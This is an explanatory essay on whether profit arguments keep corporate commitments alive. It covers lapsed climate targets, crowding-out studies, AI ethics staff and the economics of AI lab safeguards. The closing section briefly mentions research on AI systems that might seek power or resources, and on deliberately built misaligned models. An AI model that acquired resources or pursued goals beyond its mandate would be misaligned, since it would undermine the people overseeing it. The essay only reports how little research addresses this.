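Most of the banks that left the alliance said they would keep their own climate targets. A bank could leave out of sincere concern about the legal risk of acting in concert and still keep its commitment. But Wells Fargo dropped its own targets for financed emissions about ten weeks after it left. It said the targets depended on conditions outside its control that had not been met.

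### Technology companies and the demand for computing

Emissions rose at the big technology companies, even though they had more money for climate action than almost anyone. Microsoft promised in January 2020 to be carbon negative by 2030, removing more carbon than it emits. In its 2025 sustainability report, Microsoft reported emissions 23.4 percent higher than in 2020. Google wanted to halve its emissions between 2019 and 2030, but by 2024 they had risen 51 percent. Amazon, which aims for net zero by 2040, emitted about 68 million tons in 2024, 6 percent more than the year before. These figures already credit the companies for the renewable electricity they bought.

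AI data centers were a large part of the reason Microsoft and Google fell further behind on their climate goals, because of the electricity they use and the concrete, steel and chips that go into them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2024 that the company's growth in AI had put its carbon "moonshot" five times as far away as in 2020. Google stopped claiming that its operations were carbon neutral, a status it had maintained since 2007 partly by buying offsets, which are payments for emission cuts made elsewhere. Neither company withdrew its 2030 goal in its 2025 report.

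The growth of AI made it much more expensive to delay a data center for the sake of these pledges. A company that waits for clean power or low-carbon steel before it opens one may lose customers to a company that doesn't. The companies still buy a great deal of clean power because they need the electricity. In 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reactor that the power company Constellation plans to restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The purchase serves both the climate pledge and the business. Low-carbon concrete does much less for the business because it doesn't increase what a data center earns.

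### Targets that disappeared

Most companies can let a climate target lapse without anyone noticing. Almost a third of the companies that Jiang and colleagues followed never disclosed what became of their 2020 targets. The researchers used reports companies filed with CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of either the company's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought. On average, the companies had promised to cut these emissions by about 24 percent.

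The study counted a target as disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it before the final year without meeting it. Only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of them. Companies leaving CDP do not explain them either, because the study excluded those companies. In the energy industry, only two companies reported missing a target, but 39 percent let theirs disappear, the highest share of any industry.

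Targets disappeared more often in countries with carbon pricing or mandatory environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under greater pressure to succeed may prefer silence to admitting failure, although it's also possible that companies elsewhere report their successes less accurately. Targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and among companies whose emissions the media covered more.

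The researchers also tested whether missed targets had drawn so little reaction because investors had already responded to earlier progress reports, or had excused companies for aiming high or for being hit by the pandemic. None of these explained it. The one penalty they found in these tests came from the ratings firm MSCI, which gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed easy targets.

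Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets. All of them had met their targets, and all received press coverage. Announcing a target did not noticeably raise a company's share price, but it brought better ratings and coverage at the start, years before most of the work was due. The company could usually stop reporting without penalty, so the exit cost in the survival formula was close to zero.

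The companies that did admit failure fared worse. Kraft Heinz and FedEx, whose missed targets made headlines, both received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Jiang and colleagues warn that this punishes companies more for admitting failure than for failing. Overall performance may be worse than these figures show, because companies reported their own results and those with 2020 targets had better environmental records than other companies that file with CDP.

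### Revising a target and keeping one

These findings give some support for revising targets in public. A company that keeps an unreachable target on its website misleads investors, and governments may plan around emission cuts that will never happen. An open revision at least lets people object. It can also be useful to others. When FedEx explained that it had struggled to find enough low-carbon aviation fuel, it drew attention to the shortage.

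Whether a revision is honest depends partly on why the company changed the target. Unilever needed a supply of recycled plastic that it didn't fully control, and FedEx needed fuel that hardly anyone was making. BP could still have met its output target, because an oil company can always produce less oil, but the target had become unattractive. Auchincloss was fairly open about this. He said BP had misjudged the speed of the transition, which is a reason to expect lower profits but doesn't show that BP couldn't have kept its word.

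Most companies have not publicly weakened or dropped their climate pledges. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025, compared with 34 percent in the Russell 3000, a broader index that includes many smaller firms. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Net Zero Tracker, 2025) found that "rollbacks remain the exception" and that the number of company pledges was still growing. But companies can keep targets they are far from meeting, and Tonello warned that many of the targets were at risk.

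The surviving targets also vary in quality. The research groups NewClimate Institute and Carbon Market Watch examined 55 large companies in 2025 and judged that none had a climate strategy of "high or reasonable integrity", according to DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025*. Apple, H&M and Stellantis were among the few rated moderate. Apple said in 2025 that it had cut its emissions by more than 60 percent since 2015. It was earning some of the largest profits in the world during that time, so we can't tell from its record what it would do if the program became a burden.

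Many of the targets that companies kept were still profitable or cost little. BP had cut emissions from its own operations by about 38 percent since 2019, well beyond its goal of 20 percent by 2025. In the reset, it kept a 2030 target for these emissions but loosened it from a 50 percent cut to 45–50 percent, as Argus Media noted. Some of these cuts pay for themselves because a company can sell the gas it stops leaking or burning off. Contracts for renewable electricity can also protect a company from swings in power prices.

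BP and Shell both kept their 2050 climate targets while weakening or dropping the ones for 2030 and 2035, which would have required them to change their investments now. A company can keep a distant target for years before it has to do much to meet it, so keeping one is weak evidence of commitment.

Companies that kept a climate target at a known and lasting loss are harder to find. Some may exist, especially where a family or foundation owns the shares, but few companies publish what a target costs them each year, and one losing money on principle would have good reason not to tell its investors how much.

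## What profit arguments do to the people who use and hear them

A company's accounts seldom show how much money its leaders would give up for a moral reason. Psychologists and economists have studied this question by testing how introducing money affects people's sense of duty. If talk of profit weakens that sense of duty, it lowers M in the survival formula, the sum that decision-makers will forgo, while the program is still profitable, but the damage would appear only after the business case reverses.

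Profit arguments may also help a program get started, and they may change what it covers. Researchers have tested how well such arguments win support, and staff have described in interviews how these arguments narrow the work. Hardly anyone has measured whether programs justified as profitable end sooner once they stop being profitable.

### What a fine did at day-care centers

Economists call it crowding out when a payment or penalty displaces a motive that people already had. The best-known evidence comes from private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents came after the four o'clock closing time. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late arrivals at ten centers over 20 weeks. In the fifth week, six randomly selected centers began charging 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. Those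 six dropped the fine without explanation in the seventeenth week, and the other four never had one.

| Average late arrivals per center per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the centers removed it. The four weeks after the removal, though a short period, are the closest parallel to a reversal, because parents no longer had a financial reason to be punctual and their earlier restraint did not return. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the design at ten centers in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* and recorded a further increase in the three weeks after the fine ended. Chance alone would rarely produce an increase that large (p = 0.0045). In the fined centers,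 lateness rose most among families who had already been late most often.

One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two explanations for the original result was that parents may have regarded the teacher who stayed late as doing them a favor, which they should not abuse. On this account, the fine turned the favor into a service they could buy, and they went on treating it as a service when its price fell to zero.

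The alternative explanation is that the fine changed the penalty parents expected, not their moral motives. Their contract did not say what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the center would expel their child. Parents could infer from the small fine that nothing worse would follow, and they still knew this after the fine ended. The researchers could not rule out either explanation, so the study is weaker evidence about moral motives than its fame suggests.

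Another of their experiments is harder to explain by fear of an unknown penalty. They paid people 60 shekels to attempt 50 questions from an IQ test and promised some of them a bonus for each correct answer. People promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those promised no bonus and those promised one or three shekels, so a larger payment can apparently offset whatever harm a tiny one does.

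Fines don't always backfire. Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, began fining parents who came late to its 32 after-school centers in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) found in *La construction d’une sanction* that late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents beforehand and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, not by its cost. That suggests a financial penalty can work alongside a moral reason. But the fine also rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude children as a last resort, so the harsher penalty may explain the drop.

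In a survey about the day-care situation, respondents said they would be late less often under a fine, and as often as before once it was removed. These answers are weaker evidence than the actual behavior of the parents in Haifa, but they are another reason not to treat crowding out as a general law.

Like a fine, a business case attaches a sum of money to something people may have regarded as a duty. But the parents paid the fine themselves and got something they wanted in return. A business case is an argument, and most of the managers who hear it already think about money routinely. The closest corporate parallel to the Haifa fine is Meta, which compared its revenue from scam ads with the fines it expected and treated the fines as the price of running the ads. The day-care studies can't show whether a manager who hears that safety is profitable comes to care less about safety itself.

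### Whether profit is the better argument

Employees who want their company to act on a social problem tend to think they should talk about money. Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals?*, found that moral language influenced managers more. In part of the research, described in CleanLink's *Study Shows Success In Sustainability*, the researchers asked more than 400 US employees whether they had ever urged their employer to take a stand on a social or environmental issue, and about half had. The researchers then compared the arguments those employees had used with how their managers responded. They counted an attempt as successful if the manager looked into the time, money and resources required.

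The moral argument worked best when the employee connected it to the company's own values and mission. In an early version of the work, which covered five studies, Mayer (2016) reported that the business case had no effect and the moral case sometimes helped. The published research also included an experiment. According to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, Mayer explains that a moral appeal of this kind makes managers expect to feel guilty, which motivates them to commit resources.

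Employees choose arguments to suit their boss, which weakens the survey evidence. Someone at a company that is proud of its environmental record is more likely to try a moral appeal, and any appeal is more likely to succeed there. The experiment helps with this problem, but the measure of success is still modest, since a manager who asks what a program would cost has not yet paid for it, let alone kept it going at a loss.

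In Ethical Systems' *Featured Collaborator of July/August*, Mayer also described related research on hiring. Managers were more likely to make hiring decisions that increased diversity when their organizations made a moral case rather than a business case for a diverse workforce. Because the managers were making decisions, the result is closer to what a company actually does.

If the business case moved executives to act, those who believe it should be more willing to invest in social responsibility. Hafenbrädl and Waeger (2017), in *Ideology and the Micro-foundations of CSR*, found in four studies that managers believed in the business case because of a "fair market ideology", a tendency to idealize the market economy, rather than because of the evidence. People who think markets are fair readily assume that responsibility and profit go together.

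According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, these believers also tended to be less interested in investing in responsible projects because they were less receptive to the moral outrage that such projects are meant to address. IESE Business School (2017), where Hafenbrädl teaches, also attributes their reluctance to a lack of moral emotions.

The finding does not establish that believing the business case dulls an executive's conscience, because the same ideology may produce both the belief and the lack of outrage. If so, persuading a skeptical colleague that safety pays would do no harm. The finding is still awkward for advocates who rely on profit arguments, because an executive who accepts the business case may be among the least willing to spend money on the program and may have little moral reason to keep it once the business case reverses.

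### How the business case sounds to recruits

A profit argument also reaches people outside the boardroom, including those the program is supposed to help. In *The business case for diversity backfires*, Georgeac and Rattan (2023) used an algorithm to sort large companies' explanations of why diversity matters into the business case, that it improves performance, and the fairness case, that it is right. About 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies made the business case. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why the business case for diversity can backfire* puts the share making the fairness case at 5 percent, while Smith School of Business' *The problem with how we talk about diversity* puts it at 1 percent.

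In the experiments, people read a company's justification for diversity and said how much they expected to belong there. In the first, 151 LGBTQ+ professionals were randomly assigned to read either the business case or the fairness case, and those who read the business case expected to belong less and found the company less attractive. A study of 371 people found the same result for women seeking jobs in science and technology, but not for men. The result held again among 509 women in those fields and among 480 African American students. A final study of 1,019 people repeated the test with a much smaller difference in wording. The researchers attributed the effect to social identity threat, the worry that others will judge you as a member of a group.

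A plain commitment with no justification did best. One of the researchers told Time that the fairness case was sometimes as good as this neutral version and sometimes slightly worse, while the business case was much worse. Rattan, quoted by Smith School of Business, advises presenting the commitment as something that "does not need any explanation". Paul O'Neill took a similar approach to safety at Alcoa.

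The experiments measured first impressions of a company, so they don't directly show whether diversity programs last. But they suggest that if the business case discourages the people with the most at stake from joining, fewer employees will be there to object or resign if the program ends, so the company will have less to lose by ending it. Nobody has tested that last step.

*Happy Talk*, an *Academy of Management Journal* article, notes, however, that telling employees diversity is valuable often reduces discrimination and increases support for diversity programs. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because "valuable" need not mean profitable. The effect may also depend on the audience, since a message that reassures existing staff may put off a recruit who wonders whether the company sees her as an asset.

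### Why AI ethics staff talk about profit

Most of what researchers know about profit arguments in technology companies comes from asking the staff who use them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. More than 120 of them reported that companies prioritized building and releasing products over responsible AI work. Staff often responded by telling leaders that the work would protect customer trust and the brand and reduce future legal costs. Many described this as one of their main ways to win investment.

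Sometimes they could make the more immediate argument that customers wanted the work. In some companies, work on explaining how an AI system reaches its decisions gained support once customers asked for it. A customer's request is more convincing than a forecast about reputation, but the support it brings may last only as long as customers keep asking.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Few had any authority over the products they assessed. An applied scientist recalled being told that the product would ship in three months whatever the ethics team found. Staff got further when they presented a concern as a legal risk, a flaw in the product or a way out of a public relations crisis.

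Some interviewees appealed to profit as a tactic, to avoid an argument about values that they expected to lose. Others sincerely thought that an ethical product and a good product were much the same thing. This difference could matter if the business case reverses, because the first group still has a moral reason to continue, while the second may see no reason to when the more ethical product is no longer the better one. The study didn't follow its interviewees to find out whether this happened.

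Defenders of business language can reply that many of these teams would never have existed without it. The history of trust and safety partly supports them, since platforms spent little on it until advertisers and the press complained. Ahlawat and colleagues also borrow the idea of "soft resistance" from research on designers. Outsiders may find the staff's methods timid, but colleagues can see the same people as radicals. Small changes to everyday routines may be the most the staff can achieve, and some do reach products.

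Interviews can't show how many teams exist because of the business case. Researchers recruit people who hold these jobs or recently did, so they rarely hear about teams that companies declined to create. David Mayer's research gives some reason to doubt that profit was always the better argument. But the moral appeals he studied worked best when they fit the company's mission, and an ethics specialist asking a product manager to delay a launch may not be able to tie the request to that mission.

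### How the work narrows

An interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* who worked on fairness said of a project that addresses no legal risk in the near future and would make the product perform much worse, "There's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." Such a project has no business case, and the company faces no immediate penalty for skipping it, so the only reason left to do it would be a moral one.

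Ahlawat and colleagues called the result minimum viable ethics, after the "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough features to release. Small groups of users lost out because too few people were affected to justify a team's time. An engineer wanted to promote better local civic content on a social media platform, but the product team objected that this "little sliver of content" would not help it meet its goals.

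Legal arguments also narrowed the work. One interviewee had worked on explaining AI decisions to the people affected by them until the team turned to compliance. The interviewee felt the team was now serving the company rather than those people. Any argument that rests on the company's interest, whether legal or about profit, will tend to leave out harms that don't affect that interest.

A narrow justification can also have the opposite effect: it gets a team started, and the team may then find more to do. For example, an engineer built a tool during a tense political period to distinguish between kinds of sensitive content, and it grew into a broader project that continued after the crisis ended.

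Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, gives an example of how relying on the business case affects which problems a company addresses. A LinkedIn engineer argued that fairness is good for business because a biased product might appeal to only one group and limit the company's growth. That is a sound reason to fix bias against potential customers, but not to protect people who will never be customers, such as the targets of a surveillance system the company sells to someone else. Green also describes ethics staff looking for reforms that a company could easily make but hasn't yet, which tend to be cheap.

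The profit argument also sets a standard of proof. An intern interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* worked at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. Even if the product was harming users, his team had to show convincingly that leaving it alone would cost the company more money than adding friction, meaning features that slow users down. He saw no evidence that strong during his time there.

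Others avoided the subject of harm. A doctoral student who had worked at several companies told the same researchers that she hardly ever said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This worked for her, but her colleagues may never have learned the moral reason for the change. If she left and the change began to hurt the product, they would have had no reason to defend it.

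### Decoupling when staff follow the policy

Staff can persuade a company to adopt a policy and still fail to change the product. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, based on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on AI ethics, points out that decoupling can occur even when employees follow a policy, if the policy has little effect on the intended outcome. This kind of decoupling is harder to spot than the kind where employees ignore the policy, because the company can produce records of real work.

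In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, one interviewee's team managed to add a fairness measure to the system that engineers used to test product changes, but found it harder to get people to act on the results. Ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, since measuring requires little from a product team, while a fix may delay a launch or remove a feature.

Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in many studies thought profit arguments were more likely to produce surface compliance than real change. Some companies adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, and some applied ethical practices only where these suited the business. This is informed opinion from people who saw the results, but they had no comparison group. Staff may use profit arguments because their company responds to nothing else, and such a company would probably do superficial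 work whatever they said.

The review also found signs of progress. Studies published since 2023 describe more specialist jobs and more routine fairness testing, and some companies now count documentation toward an employee's performance targets. This is evidence against the view that business language achieves nothing. But much of the evidence comes from practitioners' accounts of their own companies, and a company can complete more reviews without making its products safer.

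### Whether the programs last

None of these studies followed programs with different justifications through a reversal of the business case. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used controlled experiments. The experiments on diversity and moral persuasion ended well before anyone had to decide whether to keep a program that was losing money. Only the day-care studies observed people after a financial incentive was introduced and then removed, and those people were parents, not companies.

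Ethics staff felt insecure. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that the teams' work could be "wiped out overnight", and several lost their jobs in layoffs before or after their interviews. But the interviews were held between February and July 2023, when technology companies were cutting staff of every kind, and they do not show that teams defended on moral grounds were any safer.

Google's record suggests that moral origins do not guarantee that a commitment will last. In 2018 journalists revealed that the company was helping the US Defense Department analyze drone footage under Project Maven. After employees raised ethical objections, Google withdrew and wrote AI ethics guidelines. Several years later, Green notes, it was aggressively pursuing new military contracts. The objections had changed Google's decision about Maven, but military work was still financially attractive.

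The narrowing may even help some programs survive, because a profit argument can reduce a commitment to the parts that nobody has much reason to remove. In the 2008–09 recession, companies made smaller cuts to activities built into their routines. A fairness measure built into a company's testing system costs little to keep and could likewise outlast the team that designed it. A broader ethics program does more while it exists, but someone has to renew its budget every year.

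The recent retreat from diversity programs at many US companies is probably a weak test of these claims, even though researchers had already classified how companies justified the programs. If between 1 and 5 percent of the 410 cases in the Fortune 500 study appealed to fairness, that is only about 4 to 20 companies. They probably also differed from the rest in other ways, such as their industry, their customers and their leaders' politics.

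In a better test, researchers would randomly give managers either a profit reason or a moral reason for the same program and let them run it while it was profitable. The researchers would then make it unprofitable by the same amount for everyone and record who kept it, for how long and at what cost. They would also need a group that received both reasons, since most companies give both.

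## Why AI labs say that safety pays, and where it stops paying

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, gives both moral and commercial reasons for its safety work. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was putting products ahead of safety, and at first they had no idea how Anthropic would make money. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, later saw "synergies" between safety research and the models large companies wanted to buy. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, quotes him: "Businesses value trust and reliability."

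### The race to the top

Amodei also hopes that competition for staff and customers will make other labs safer. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* covered an early version of this argument in 2024. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when a lab adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the lab because of it. He asks those candidates to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei calls these "market-like forces" and compares them to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

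A safety practice can spread to rival labs without paying for itself at the lab that starts it, as long as rivals lose something they want, such as a good researcher, when they fail to copy it. This should work best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can adopt cheaply, such as publishing safety research. Losing a few recruits is less likely to persuade a rival to postpone a product it expects to earn billions.

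Amodei's evidence is his own hiring experience. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, but he doesn't say how many came because of a particular practice, or which rivals adopted safer practices. Those that did may also have had other reasons, such as pressure from regulators. Staff do sometimes leave over safety. OpenAI lost roughly half of its AI safety researchers in 2024, and some complained that it had neglected their work. But it had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so the departures do not seem to have hurt it much commercially.

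Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom. He adds that a lab can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards when it leads the industry, although staying ahead speeds up the whole field. A lab that wants its rivals to be more careful therefore has a reason to develop AI faster.

Some people in AI safety go further and want safety work itself to become a business. Nonprofits in the field depend on a few donors. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 ended a fund that had granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months. A company with paying customers would not depend on one donor, and it would learn quickly whether anyone found its work useful. Cybersecurity grew this way, as expensive breaches created demand for firms such as CrowdStrike. But companies buy cybersecurity mostly to protect themselves, and they have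 less reason to pay for protection against dangers to other people. Critics also worry that safety start-ups would gradually shift their work to whatever their customers wanted.

### Why the market rewards too little safety

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accepted that AI labs have the usual business reasons to be careful, such as keeping customers and avoiding lawsuits. But the three, who then worked at OpenAI, doubted that these reasons would be strong enough. Buyers can't inspect a complex model any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software, and the lab itself may misjudge the danger. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor way for customers to learn about a system whose first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

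Many of the people at risk are not customers. When a court buys a biased tool for predicting who will reoffend, the bias harms defendants. A company also can't lose more than it owns. If a $100 billion penalty would bankrupt a lab, the lab has no more financial reason to prevent a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage than one that would do $100 billion. Insurers could reward safer labs with lower premiums, but Askell and colleagues noted that the largest harms might exceed what an insurer could cover.

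Competition makes this worse if the first company to release a system earns the most. When one lab cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs to catch up. If they all make similar cuts, their relative positions stay about the same, but their products are more dangerous. Drug companies also race to market, but regulation and liability stop them from cutting safety as far.

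The argument depends on coming first being a real advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that it may not be, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research. To study a bad case, they assumed that labs care only about profit, though they did not believe it. They warned that treating companies as if they care only about profit can make it true, much as Paul O'Neill feared at Alcoa.

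### Who benefits from safety work

"AI safety" covers work that benefits different people. The business case for this work is strong when customers benefit and can see that they do, but weak when most of the benefit goes to outsiders.

| Safety work | Who benefits most | Can a buyer see it? | Does a rival gain by skipping it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a model reliable and able to follow instructions | The customer | Yes, in everyday use | No, because its product gets worse |
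| Securing customers' data and resisting misuse | The customer and the lab, which avoid losses and lawsuits | Partly, through contracts, audits and published tests | Often, until something goes wrong |
| Withholding a dangerous model, pausing training, or guarding a model against theft by a foreign state | Mostly people outside the company | Rarely, except as a delay or a missing product | Yes, because it sells sooner and spends less |

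Some safety measures benefit both the company and the public. A filter that stops a company's chatbot from giving criminals advice protects the company from embarrassment and the public from crime. Security against model theft protects a lab's lead, so the lab would pay for some of it out of self-interest. But stopping a foreign intelligence service costs far more than stopping an ordinary thief, and much of the extra benefit goes to people whom that service might attack with the stolen model.

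A lab that withholds a dangerous model gets little credit from the people it protects, because they may never learn that they were at risk. Its customers notice only that they can't buy the model. Pausing is even harder if rivals keep going. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged this problem when it softened its central safety commitment in February 2026.

### What business customers pay for

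The best evidence that safety attracts customers comes from Salesforce, a large business-software company. Its head of technology partnerships told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure than competing models. Salesforce has invested in Anthropic, so its account is not neutral, but its customers had no such financial interest.

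Kahn nevertheless concluded that Claude was winning business customers largely because it performed better, especially at writing code. Figma, a design-software company, chose it for that reason, and Microsoft found it better at spreadsheets and presentations. Anthropic's investor Menlo Ventures estimated that the company had about a third of the business market, compared with 25 percent for OpenAI, which disputed the figures. Even if the figures are right, we can't tell from them why customers chose Claude.

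Anthropic's executives describe reliability and safety as almost inseparable, which makes the business case for safety look broader than it is. Customers have good reason to pay for a model that rarely makes things up, but they are not paying Anthropic to delay a dangerous model.

Safety can also decide whether a lab can compete for a contract. According to PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026), the smartest model can lose the contract if a customer's legal, security or compliance staff won't approve it, and rules on storing and deleting data can matter as much as intelligence. These requirements give a lab a strong reason to meet the customer's standard but little reason to exceed it.

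Surveys of businesses suggest that distrust changes how they use AI more than whether they buy it. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organizations that use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect different respondents. The organizations kept investing in tools to check their agents, so there is a market for reliability.

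Companies that sell to businesses sponsored some of the other research. *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study by the software vendor Riverbed in which firms kept spending heavily on AI although they trusted it less. *Data Security and Lack of Trust Among Top AI Concerns* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a study by Bluevine, which provides banking to small businesses. In that study, 82 percent of owners reported barriers to investing in AI, with data security and lack of trust among their main concerns. These owners were worried about their own data, which a lab can protect without making its models any less dangerous to the public.

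Price limits how much a lab can earn from being safer. In late 2025 Claude's rivals were considerably cheaper, and Kahn warned that businesses might stop paying extra for Claude as the models became more alike. Talking about safety can also hurt a lab. Anthropic's warnings antagonized officials in the Trump administration, and Fortune (2026) suggested that Amodei's habit of discussing AI's dangers could be adding to public distrust of the industry, even if it reassures corporate buyers.

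### A safeguard that customers rejected

In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a safeguard that inconvenienced its business customers. It began keeping their conversations with its new Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for at least 30 days to detect misuse, such as fraud and cyberattacks. Some customers had contracts under which Anthropic stored none of their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the new rule overrode those contracts and that customers could not opt out. Anthropic let these customers keep their old terms only if they stayed with earlier models.

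Customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, while OpenAI and other rivals still offered to store nothing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the policy "a big unforced error". Anthropic dropped the requirement in September, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It announced a replacement that would keep the data in customer-controlled cloud storage, and said this would be just as private as storing nothing while still preventing misuse very effectively.

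The original rule lasted about three months. It burdened customers, because another company held their confidential material, while much of the benefit went to potential victims of fraud and hacking. Rivals could win business by not having the rule. One would expect a safeguard to fail under these conditions.

Anthropic chose to replace the safeguard, though, rather than drop it. If the new system works as described, pressure from customers led the company to a design that protects the public with less burden on customers. But Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no stored data before the replacement was ready, accepting a period of weaker protection to satisfy them.

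### What consumers pay for

Consumers can trust a lab and still use another company's product. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Claude was trusted more than ChatGPT by 59 percent of the people who ranked both, and more than Google's Gemini by 66 percent of those who ranked both. But only 7 percent of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58 percent for ChatGPT. About a third of each product's users had a paid plan.

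Most of the trust in Claude came from people who already used it. Of its users, 76 percent put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. Non-users thought more highly of ChatGPT and Gemini. The survey can't show whether using Claude builds trust or trusting people choose Claude. Either way, a reputation for safety does not seem to have reached the people Anthropic would most like to attract.

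Zou, of the company Profound, also asked people to choose between hypothetical subscriptions. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to prevent humans from reading their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep the conversations out of AI training. Price was the main reason for 38 percent of choices. No real money was involved, and only 18 percent of users had ever bought a plan for better privacy. About 60 percent did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, so they could hardly reward a lab for its policy.

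Labs sometimes have staff read suspicious conversations to investigate misuse, so the feature these users valued most could make a model less safe for everyone else. Anthropic's customers and its safety staff disagreed about stored data for the same reason.

Trust may bring a lab more customers without letting it charge each of them more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee for an AI agent, but among those willing to pay, trust did not predict a higher amount. A lab that makes a profit on each of these customers still has something to lose by betraying them, as in Klein and Leffler's model.

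People ask for more safety when they are consulted as citizens. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 14,239 people choose between possible rules for AI at work, in policing and in war. Making safety the aim raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points, while leaving the rules to technology companies lowered it by about 3 points. Supporting a rule costs respondents nothing, so the result doesn't predict what anyone would pay. But it fits the view that people want protection from dangers they can't reduce by choosing a different chatbot.

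### When a safeguard breaks even

A safeguard can drive away some customers and attract others. Suppose a lab has 100,000 business customers and earns $10,000 a year from each after the cost of serving them. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons would cost $20 million a year to run. It would also refuse some harmless questions from biologists, and 3,000 customers would leave because of it, costing the lab another $30 million a year.

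Other customers, such as hospitals, join or stay because the filter reassures them. Let G be the number of these customers, L the number who leave, m the yearly profit from each customer and F the cost of running the filter. The filter pays for itself if

G × m ≥ L × m + F, or G ≥ L + F/m

The lab needs 3,000 reassured customers to replace those who left and another 2,000 to cover the running cost, so it breaks even at 5,000. If the filter reassures 6,000 customers, the lab gains $10 million a year. If it reassures only 3,500, the lab loses $15 million a year, even though the filter prevents the same amount of harm.

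This threshold still applies in a race to the top. If every rival copies the filter, no lab gains an advantage from having it, but a lab that removed it would save $20 million and could attract the 3,000 customers who dislike refusals. That lab would have a financial reason to keep the filter only if removing it would drive away at least 5,000 of its customers. Competition for customers can spread a safeguard through the industry, but labs lose their financial reason to keep it once too few customers care about it.

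Better engineering can restore the business case. If the lab improves the filter so that only 1,500 customers leave, the break-even point falls to 3,500, and the filter pays for itself instead of losing $15 million a year. Research that reduces unnecessary refusals therefore pleases customers and makes a safeguard less likely to become a target for cuts.

Legal liability could close the same gap. Suppose the original filter prevents an average of $500 million a year in harm to the public. If the lab would not have to pay for that harm, its calculation leaves it out. If courts made the lab pay 3 percent of it, removing the filter would cost the lab an extra $15 million a year, and it would again break even by keeping the filter.

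### Which safety problems companies study

Published research roughly indicates where these incentives end. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39 percent, was about improving how models learn from human feedback. Researchers first developed this training as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful, so labs had a commercial reason to work on it.

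Only 4 percent of the papers dealt with the danger that AI systems might seek power. Making a system less inclined to acquire resources or pursue goals persistently could also make it less useful as an agent. Another 1 percent involved building misaligned models to study them, and none focused on the dangers of interactions between AI systems, where it can be hard to tell which company is to blame.

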